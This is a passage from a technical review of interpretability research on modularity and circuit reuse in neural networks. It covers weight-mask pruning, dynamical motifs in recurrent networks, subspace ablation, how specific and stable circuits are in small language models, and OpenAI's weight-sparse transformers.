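The networks learned two adders instead. When the researchers removed the weights for the first pair, the feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on that pair but stayed at 94% on the other. In the LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%. Removing the weights for the second pair had the reverse effect. This pattern, in which removing either part harms its own task and spares the other, is called a double dissociation. Neuroscientists treat it as the best evidence for separate modules, but here the modules are two copies of the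 same adder, so the result is not evidence of reuse.

The method can detect sharing when it exists. When the researchers copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, making the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, the masks overlapped almost completely. But a mask can miss other weights that can do the same job. When the researchers inverted a mask only in the hidden layers and left the input and output layers intact, accuracy was about 90% on both pairs, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The network evidently had redundant weights for that pair, which the researchers could not explain.

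They also found little reuse in other settings. In one, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change, but new tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones until the network ran short of free weights. When the researchers biased the masks towards old weights, the later layers did share them, so the network could reuse weights but did not learn to by default.

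Another test used commands such as "jump twice", which a network translates into "JUMP JUMP". The researchers trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind, then trained weight masks on a set in which "jump" occurred only by itself. A general rule for "twice" should have survived the masking, because commands with other verbs still required it. But the masked networks did poorly on combinations with "jump", and the LSTM's mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping. The networks therefore depended on weights for particular combinations. They may also have had a general rule, since the researchers did not look for a subnetwork that repeats any action.

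Csordás and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is routing. A layer's weights both move information and transform it, so it is hard for the network to learn to route new inputs to an existing adder in the form the adder requires. They conclude that shared inputs and outputs explain weight sharing better than task similarity does.

Transformers have an advantage here because attention can bring information from different positions to the same weights. But this only works within a layer. A transformer could use one multiplier for both products in a×b + c×d, but a×b×c needs a second multiplier in a later layer. This may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B can use the same neurons in layer 18 to add numbers, months and hours, since in each case both inputs have reached the last token by that layer.

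### Subnetworks for the parts of one rule

A network might also solve a single task by splitting it into subroutines, carrying them out in separate subnetworks and combining the results. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) call this structural compositionality. Alternatively, the network might match each input to a memorised template for the whole task.

In one of their tasks, a network receives four images, each with two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. It could do so with one subroutine that checks for containment and another that checks for contact.

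To isolate a subroutine, the researchers pruned the trained network on a version of the task where only that property mattered. With the weights $w$ frozen, they trained a number $s_i$ for each weight to minimise

$$L\big(w \odot \sigma(\beta s)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the simpler task, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask value, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping weights. During training, $\beta$ rises to 200, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1.

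The researchers then used two test sets. In the first, the odd image has shapes that touch but are not inside each other. In the second, it has one shape inside another without touching it. A modular subnetwork for "inside" should succeed on the first set and fail on the second. The network with that subnetwork removed should do the reverse.

They applied this to two image classifier designs, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, using three rules built from "inside", contact and the number of shapes. They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on whether a verb agrees with its subject and whether a word such as "themselves" agrees with the noun it refers to. In both tasks, the subroutines were checking whether each of the two words is singular or plural.

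This gave 16 combinations of model, rule and subroutine. The isolated subnetworks did significantly better at their own subroutine in all 16, but removing them produced a significant difference in only eight. The removal result is the informative one, because masks trained on random, untrained networks also produced subnetworks that favoured one subroutine, but removing those subnetworks did not give the modular pattern. The researchers compared ten of the combinations with random networks, and the effect of removal differed significantly from the random case in seven.

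Even the count of eight out of 16 may be too high. According to an appendix, *Break It Down* tried 24 mask settings for each trained network and subroutine, and kept the one that gave the greatest separation after removal on validation data. The random networks used the settings chosen for the trained ones, without a search of their own. However, each image task had only three trained networks per design, so the statistical test could have missed real effects.

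A subnetwork can also be specific without being small. In two of the three ResNet50 networks trained on number and contact, the contact subnetworks contained 31% to 42% of the weights under consideration, while the number subnetworks contained less than 3%. The paper nevertheless describes the contact detector as small and modular, and the number detector as more diffuse.

When BERT-Small was first pretrained on ordinary text, removal separated the subroutines more reliably in every language task. Pretraining the image classifiers without labels made no clear difference. Perhaps learning from ordinary text leads a model to track singular and plural words separately, since the distinction matters in many sentences.

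Lepori and colleagues make no claim about how any subroutine works. In the sentences they used to test agreement, the subject was always the second word, so the agreement subnetwork might only check that word. They also had to specify each subroutine in advance, and they did not test whether a subnetwork also served a second rule.

### Dynamical motifs in recurrent networks

The evidence of reuse is better for recurrent networks, although it concerns patterns of activity rather than sets of weights. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 related tasks. In one task, the network receives a direction as input, waits, and then responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction.

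Leaving out noise, the network's state $h$ changes over time as

$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \sigma(W_{rec}h + W_{in}u + b)$$

where $u$ is the input, the matrices and $b$ are learned, $\tau$ sets the speed and $\sigma$ is here the units' activation function. While the input stays constant, the states where $dh/dt = 0$ are fixed points, and the state moves towards some of them and away from others. A ring of stable fixed points can store a direction, because the state settles at one place on the ring and remains there after the stimulus disappears. The researchers call a recurring pattern like this, which carries out a particular computation, a dynamical motif.

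To find out whether two tasks used the same motif, they gradually changed the input from that of task A to that of task B:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_A + \alpha\,u_B$$

Driscoll and colleagues counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly as α rose from 0 to 1. Several tasks that involve remembering a direction shared one ring, and two that involve remembering a category shared a pair of fixed points. But the relevant fixed point jumped between a task with a delayed response in the opposite direction and one with an immediate response in the same direction. A few tasks had motifs of their own. They caution that another path between two inputs might reveal a shared fixed point that they missed.

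Two-task networks almost ten times larger still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. The 15 tasks use the same output units, unlike the two sums in the double-addition test, which makes the results compatible with the view that shared inputs and outputs encourage reuse. But common outputs cannot be the whole explanation, because only tasks with similar steps shared motifs.

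Ablations linked the motifs to behaviour. In networks whose units can only have positive activity, different motifs depended on different clusters of units. Switching off one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, and it distorted the fixed points when the network had to respond but not when it was viewing the stimulus. Switching off another cluster disrupted responses in the opposite direction but barely changed the fixed points for responses in the same direction. These clusters are specific and reused, which makes them good candidates for subroutines, but the networks were small and researchers designed the training tasks to overlap.

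Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in networks that use the tanh function, which lets activity range from −1 to 1. These clusters did not correspond to individual units, so switching off one unit at a time would not reveal them.

### Three levels of separation

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) turns this observation into a test with three levels. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs signal p for one task and signal q for another. The table shows how it might store them.

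| Level | First neuron | Second neuron | How to separate the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | p | q | Sort the neurons by task |
| Rotated subspaces | p + q | p − q | Rotate the axes by 45° |
| General linear subspaces | p + q | q | Subtract the second neuron from the first |

In the second case, the directions for p and q are at right angles, so a rotation can line them up with the axes. In the third, they are only 45° apart, and separating them requires a transformation that stretches or skews the space.

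For a real network with activity $h$, the researchers search for a matrix $Q$ that divides the activity into three blocks:

$$Qh = [z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{res}]$$

The first block should contain enough information for task A, the second enough for task B, and the third the rest. At the first level, $Q$ may only reorder neurons. At the second it may rotate the activity space, and at the third it may be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches that space. In recurrent networks, the researchers then set one block to zero at every time step, convert the activity back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue.

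The double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones. Negative results count as zero. In one set of networks that judged either motion or colour, normal accuracy averaged 87.2%. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour, while removing the colour subspace reduced it to 84.6% for motion and 55.8% for colour. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026, so the score calculated from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the highest realistic score is about 0.37. Only general linear subspaces achieved this separation, while neurons and rotations scored near zero.

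The researchers also trained networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks with little in common: responding opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. One network used the tanh activation function and the other used softplus, whose output is always positive.

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
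| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the tanh network, a more thorough search over groups of neurons raised the first score only to 0.08. The tasks are therefore separable in this network, but not by neuron. For the softplus network, the last level scored below the second. This should never happen, because every rotation is a linear transformation, so the search is imperfect.

### Whether the search creates the separation

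A flexible enough search might find a separation that plays no part in how the network normally works. The scores for the 11-task networks are also somewhat favourable, because the linear scores are the best obtained across several subspace sizes and limits on stretching. During training, the researchers kept the version of $Q$ that did best on an approximation of the final score, but they calculated the final score on new trials.

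Their controls make it unlikely that the selective damage is purely an artifact of the method. In ten networks trained on motion and colour, the learned transformations scored 0.261 on average. Random transformations that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, so the stretching alone does not cause selective damage. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers and repeated the search, the score was 0.010. The method also failed on pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, with a best score of 0.052 in the 11-task networks.

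The random and shuffled controls did not include the tanh network that scored 0.47, so the main evidence for that network is that the same search failed on overlapping tasks. Shuffled answers are also a weak control, because they give the search no consistent signal to find. The controls show that the separation depends on structure in the network, but they do not show that the network carries out each task in its own subspace. In the motion and colour networks, removing the remaining block reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so both tasks also depended on activity outside their own subspaces.

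The evidence for image and language models is weaker. The paper's abstract describes content and style, and grammar and meaning, as separating "under subspace ablation", but Saha and colleagues did not measure which abilities these models lost when a subspace was removed. They instead tested retrieval by finding the nearest neighbours of each image or sentence in each subspace and checking what the neighbours had in common with it.

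In the image model Swin-Base, general linear subspaces separated style from content well. The share of neighbours with the same style was 16 times as high in the style subspace as in the content subspace. With separate neurons, the two shares were almost equal. For the language model Pythia 410M, the researchers scored each subspace's advantage over the other as a fraction of its own retrieval accuracy. For the nearest neighbour alone, the grammar score rose from 0.33 with separate neurons to 0.94 with linear subspaces, and the meaning score rose from 0.16 to 0.66. Sentences with the same meaning often shared words, which made retrieval by meaning easier.

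Random labels removed the separation in Swin-Base, so these subspaces reflect real information about style and content. But a network can contain information along a direction without depending on it. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction explained 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The retrieval results therefore show that grammar and meaning can be read from different subspaces of a language model, but they don't show that the model processes them separately.

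## Are circuits specific to their tasks? A survey of six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of six tasks independently, whereas a search for separate subspaces starts from two tasks and looks for a way to divide them. They then removed one circuit at a time and checked which tasks the models did worse on. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, a version of each trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3-4B. As in activation patching, they paired each prompt with another that differed in the information the model needed.

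| Task | What the model does | What changes in the partner prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two numbers, as in "47 + 63 =" | The whole sum |
| Boolean logic | Evaluates "true and (false or true)" | One word, which reverses the answer |
| Indirect object | Completes a sentence about two people | The two names swap places |
| Copying colours | Picks the colour of an object described in the prompt from labelled options | The order of the options |
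| ARC Easy | Answers easier multiple-choice science questions | The order of the options |
| ARC Challenge | Answers harder multiple-choice science questions | The order of the options |

### Estimating the effect of every part

Activation patching needs a separate run for each part, which is too slow for a model with more than 200,000 neurons. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together from gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a part's activity changed slightly. If $a$ is a part's activity on the original prompt, $a'$ is its activity on the partner prompt, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer, the simplest estimate is

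$$\text{score} = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This is like predicting how far a car will travel from its current speed. The prediction is good only if the speed stays about the same, and a part whose gradient happens to be near zero gets a low score even if patching it would change the answer. Li and Subramani used two methods that try to correct this:

- Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts.
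- Relevance patching (RelP) changes how the gradient is calculated. For example, it treats attention scores as fixed.

For each example, they kept the 10% of components with the largest scores, positive or negative. They separately did the same for individual MLP neurons.

### Measuring consistency, specificity and overlap

Let $C_i$ be the circuit for example $i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every part that appears in at least half of the $n$ example circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

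$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, let $\Delta_{A\leftarrow B}$ be the drop in accuracy on task A when the researchers remove task B's circuit. With $T$ tasks, the specificity gap for task A is the drop from removing its own circuit minus the average drop from removing the others:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_{A\leftarrow A} - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_{A\leftarrow B}$$

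Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits with the same formula as Mondorf and colleagues, the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose a researcher finds these circuits for four sums:

| Example | Circuit | Share in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First sum | a, b, c, d | 100% |
| Second sum | a, b, c, e | 75% |
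| Third sum | a, b, c, f | 75% |
| Fourth sum | a, b, d, g | 75% |

Parts a, b, c and d each appear at least twice, so they form the addition circuit, which has a consistency of about 81%. If the logic circuit is a, b, c and h, the two circuits share three of their five distinct parts, an overlap of 0.6. In this example, accuracy on addition is normally 95%. It falls to 5% without the addition circuit, and to 10% and 20% without the circuits for two other tasks. These are drops of 90, 85 and 75 points. The specificity gap is the first drop minus the average of the other two, or 90 − 80 = 10 points.

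Li and Subramani also measured each circuit's necessity by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a random set that had the same number of heads and MLP blocks, or the same number of neurons. A necessity of 0.5 means that removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the random set did, by an amount equal to half the model's normal accuracy.

### Components recur, neurons specialise

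Component circuits were consistent but not specific. Under EAP-IG, their median consistency was 88.6%, but removing a task's own circuit did barely more damage than removing another task's. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but their consistency was only about 4%. The table shows averages over the five models and six tasks, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Parts | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
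|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Almost all of the 5.4-point gap comes from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The other three models had gaps close to zero. The RelP component circuits were also barely necessary, so removing them caused little damage to compare.

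Li and Subramani also tried features in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing a task's own feature circuit lowered accuracy more than removing another task's did. The difference averaged 28.3% of the task's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neuron circuits. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many parts. But their average consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Using autoencoders with four times as many features did not make the circuits more consistent.

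Even the task-specific circuits were not cleanly separate. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron or feature circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's circuit still eliminated 26% to 31% of accuracy on these four tasks.

### Addition and the indirect object

Among the component circuits, the one for addition was the most clearly specific to its task. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components in both circuits from those in only one. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the components found only in a task's own circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The addition result fits the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B that a small set of neurons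 in one layer does much of the adding.

Removing the neuron circuit for naming the indirect object left accuracy unchanged, so the circuit was neither necessary nor specific. One likely reason is that the neuron circuits include only MLP neurons, while Wang and colleagues found attention heads that perform this task in GPT-2 small.

Another possible reason is that the features that select the name differ between prompts, while those that recur across prompts represent the sentence template. Li and Subramani draw this conclusion because removing the 256 recurring features left Gemma's accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable.

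Some of the other gaps are hard to interpret. On held-out logic problems, which have two possible answers, Gemma 2 2B was right only 51% of the time, so ablation could hardly make it worse. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are two halves of one benchmark, and three of the six tasks are multiple-choice. A part that matches an answer to its label should serve all three, but such sharing counts as a failure under the specificity gap.

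### Circuits that contain most of the MLP blocks

The size of the component circuits probably explains much of their overlap. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28 MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Two circuits that each contain nearly every MLP block must overlap, and removing either will ruin performance on most tasks. If both removals leave the model unable to answer, the specificity gap is zero even if one circuit is more important to the task.

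Smaller circuits support this explanation. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most of the models. In the Gemma models, it consisted of a few MLP blocks, mostly in the last layers. Mean ablation, which is gentler than zero ablation, produced gaps nearly as small, so the choice of zero ablation is not the main problem.

High consistency is also weak evidence that a model has learned a method. Li and Subramani followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through training, counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Consistency was highest early in training, at 44% to 67%, when the model was still near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks. The components that recurred then could not have been carrying out a successful method for those tasks.

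### Two methods, two circuits

The components in a circuit depended more on the method used to find it than on the task. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when both were found with EAP-IG and about 0.38 when both were found with RelP. Random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.05.

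EAP-IG also selected more MLP blocks in early layers, while RelP selected components later in the network. Removing EAP-IG's circuits did more damage, but that doesn't make them better descriptions of a task, because removing an early block that all later processing needs would also do a lot of damage. The two methods' results agreed much better on the broad finding that neuron circuits are specific, so that finding deserves more confidence than any particular list of components.

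### How stable a circuit is

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) had already questioned the reliability of circuit discovery. They treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They first measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, without gradients. A connection's effect typically varied from one prompt to another by about half its average size. When they estimated the effects with the simple gradient formula instead, the variation increased, often to more than the average effect.

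Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search for circuits in three models on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in which some examples appeared several times and others not at all. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 0.8.

Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. In an instruction-trained Llama model, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.086 for the greater-than task and 0.071 for the indirect-object task. But these circuits were poor. For the indirect-object task, their output differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. They also had at most 12 connections, so small changes can easily alter much of the circuit.

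Part of the instability is measurement error that better methods can reduce. EAP-IG gives every step between two prompts equal weight, even if a part's activity changes during only one step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weighted each step by how much the activity changed. Circuits found this way from different samples of the same data overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

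Wording still affected the circuits, even with better scoring. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of about 0.80 after rephrasing prompts, but they did not rephrase the prompts for the verb task, and they compared circuits averaged over many prompts.

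*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports intermediate overlap between circuits for variants of the same task, with averages of 0.30 to 0.66. Circuits can overlap considerably without being interchangeable. In one case, the circuits for two variants had an overlap of 0.46, but the first variant's circuit scored 39% on the second variant, compared with 93% for the second variant's own circuit.

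Details unrelated to the task can change which circuit a method finds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that an automated search that examines a model's heads layer by layer produced substantially different circuits when the order of the heads within each layer changed. With simple attribution patching, changing only the names in indirect-object prompts changed the circuit, although that method's circuits performed poorly on the task.

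A change of circuit can also indicate that the model treats two kinds of input differently. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) avoided the need for a cutoff by ranking all of a model's connections by importance and comparing the rankings. He divided addition problems for Gemma 2 2B into 64 types by the number of digits in each number. These types formed about five families with a rank correlation threshold of 0.6, but only one at 0.4, so the number of families depends on the threshold. However, problems with the longer number first consistently separated from those with the longer number second.

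Gemma's accuracy also depended on the order of the numbers, which doesn't affect their sum. It got 70% of problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47% when the order was reversed. Sun found a similar pattern in logical expressions whose only operator was "not". Adding parentheses doesn't change their value, but with them the model phi-1.5 relied on different connections and its accuracy fell by 40%. These results are correlational, but they suggest that the high consistency Li and Subramani found for two-digit sums might not extend to addition in general.

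### What the overlap could mean

The simplest explanation for the component results is that the circuits were poorly isolated, since they contain many MLP blocks and depend heavily on the method. Heads and MLP blocks may also be the wrong parts to count, because superposition lets two tasks use different features inside the same block.

Counting connections between components gives a different result. When Kisako and colleagues kept only the top 2.5% of connections, circuits for arithmetic mostly grouped separately from circuits for language. The groupings agreed moderately well across five models. Two tasks can therefore use many of the same components but pass different information between those components.

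If coarse parts were the only problem, however, neurons or features should have been both specific and consistent. Their consistency was low, but this does not rule out a shared mechanism, because different examples can use different parts of it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature handles adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and sums with other digits need other features. An orderly adder made of such features could look inconsistent by Li and Subramani's measure. A fairer test would group neurons or features by what they do before checking whether each group recurs, as Feucht and colleagues did with neurons that respond to the same period.

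Models may also contain general machinery that many tasks need. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits found with EAP-IG. Fourteen are MLP blocks whose function Li and Subramani did not investigate, and the other three are attention heads. One of these heads, in layer 4, attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, a common pattern called an attention sink.

The head in layer 15 is a better candidate for a subroutine. It directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in logic problems, and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences. It might retrieve the information each task requires, but the evidence comes from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani did not test what the head copies or what happens when only that head is removed.

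The component results don't show that models lack specialised parts, because the test removed so much of each model at once. The neuron results are better evidence, and they suggest that different tasks rely on different neurons, at least for the tasks where removing those neurons had an effect. Li and Subramani did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that require several steps.

### Which earlier claims of reuse survive

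Li and Subramani argue that earlier researchers took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether unrelated tasks needed the same components. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuits for logic and for indirect object identification were identical, although the tasks have little in common, so high overlap is not enough to show that two tasks share an algorithm.

Merullo and colleagues found a 78% overlap between the circuits for the names and colours tasks. They counted only attention heads, whereas MLP blocks account for most of the overlap in the survey. Their comparison also draws on a repair experiment, in which they correctly predicted how some heads would influence others in the second task.

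Lan and colleagues based their case for a shared sequence circuit on overlap, on what its heads attend to, and on the failure of the indirect-object circuit on sequences. But they also found that head 0.1, in GPT-2 small's first layer, was important, and their main account gives it no role. Removing it reduced performance by 44% to 79%, and for numerals and number words it mattered more than any of the three heads in that account. A head this early could be doing general processing that many tasks rely on, and testing it on unrelated tasks would help show whether it is.

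Mondorf and colleagues ran each circuit on the other circuits' tasks, which tests specificity more directly than counting shared parts but also has problems. Kisako and colleagues found that a circuit for spelling out an expression could sometimes calculate its value as well. They suspect that their fixed limit of 2.5% let in connections that spelling does not need, because the effect shrank when they kept only as many connections as each task required. Hanna and colleagues add that a circuit can score well on another task because it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

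These objections apply less to the evidence for shared addition in Llama 3.1 8B, because moving a sum from one task into another works only if the model represents the sum compatibly in both. But the specificity of those neurons remains untested.

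## Networks trained to have few connections

The circuits that Li and Subramani removed may have overlapped partly because ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's parts separate. Several teams have changed training to see whether separate, readable parts then appear. The most detailed results come from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

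### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream, so the model can spread one concept over many dimensions without extra connections. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept leaves fewer of them for the rest of the model's computation.

Gao and colleagues started with dense models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

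The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit of individual neurons and dimensions with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activity over the training data.

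On average, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections:

1. At the opening quotation mark, a neuron in the first MLP block detects that a string has begun. It responds to both kinds of mark.
2. A second neuron in the same block records the kind of mark. It is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
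3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

The neurons and attention dimensions in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not used for the task. Only some of the circuit's parts respond to a single thing throughout the training data.

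A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the full model did often fail to close long nested lists correctly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors. These predictions are stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because they concern inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

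Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, and chose those three because they looked simple. Their account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention dimensions.

### How far the pruned circuits match the model

The circuits passed tests of sufficiency and necessity. Each reached the target loss with the rest of the network ablated, and removing a circuit from the intact network severely damaged performance on its task. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits do not meet the standards of causal scrubbing. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant activity with activity from other text was a much harder test than replacing it with an average.

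Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) largely reproduced the smaller circuits on simple English stories but found that they could misrepresent the model. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

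Another test used sentences about two people, where the right pronoun referred to the first. In the sentences Drori used to search for circuits, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second person. When both people had the same sex, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits evidently used this shortcut, which the full model could not have been relying on.

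Drori replaced removed activity with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced it with its average. Using zero usually gives smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages might have been more faithful. He attributes the problem to the search for circuits and says his results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. They still weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, because a search that can build a circuit for a nonsense task may also make real circuits look smaller than they are.

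Showing that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a task also doesn't show that it is specific to that task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, came closer to testing specificity with models that predict the next step of short logical proofs, some using one rule and others combining several. The circuits for combined proofs contained parts absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these extra parts from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on its accuracy on proofs that used one rule. One would expect this result if the model reused its circuits for single rules and added parts to combine them.

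### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both.

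Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described keeping larger models readable as a challenge in November 2026.

They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP block to translate activity between the models. The training encouraged the models to be interchangeable, so that a computation could start in one, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction.

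In one test, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

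The dense model therefore represents the kind of quotation mark in a form that the bridge can translate. The test does not show that the dense model computes this through the same few connections, because the edit changes the result of a computation without showing how the model normally produces it.

### What a single weight is for

The weights in one task's circuit may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text. They automated the process:

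1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs. A program might pick out every "import" or "from" in Python code.
3. For each description, switch the weight on only where the description applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
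4. Switch the weight on only where the description does not apply, and measure again.
5. Keep the best description and test it on new text.

If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ its loss without the weight, and $L_f$ its loss with the weight on only where description $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A weight passed if recovery was at least 75% in step 3 and at most 25% in step 4. The description also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because one that applied everywhere would give full recovery without explaining the weight. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, recovery was 100% where the description "import or from" applied and 0% elsewhere.

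The table shows the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten more text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

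The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match any of these columns. The order of the four models stayed the same when the researchers changed the passing score or the language model that wrote the descriptions.

Pythia-70m is an ordinary language model trained on much more varied text, so its low score could have several causes. Drori's two models are a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Even in that comparison, a single weight in the dense model usually has such a small effect that chance variation can hide any pattern. The results show that single weights are a poor unit for describing dense models, but these models could still have readable parts made of many weights.

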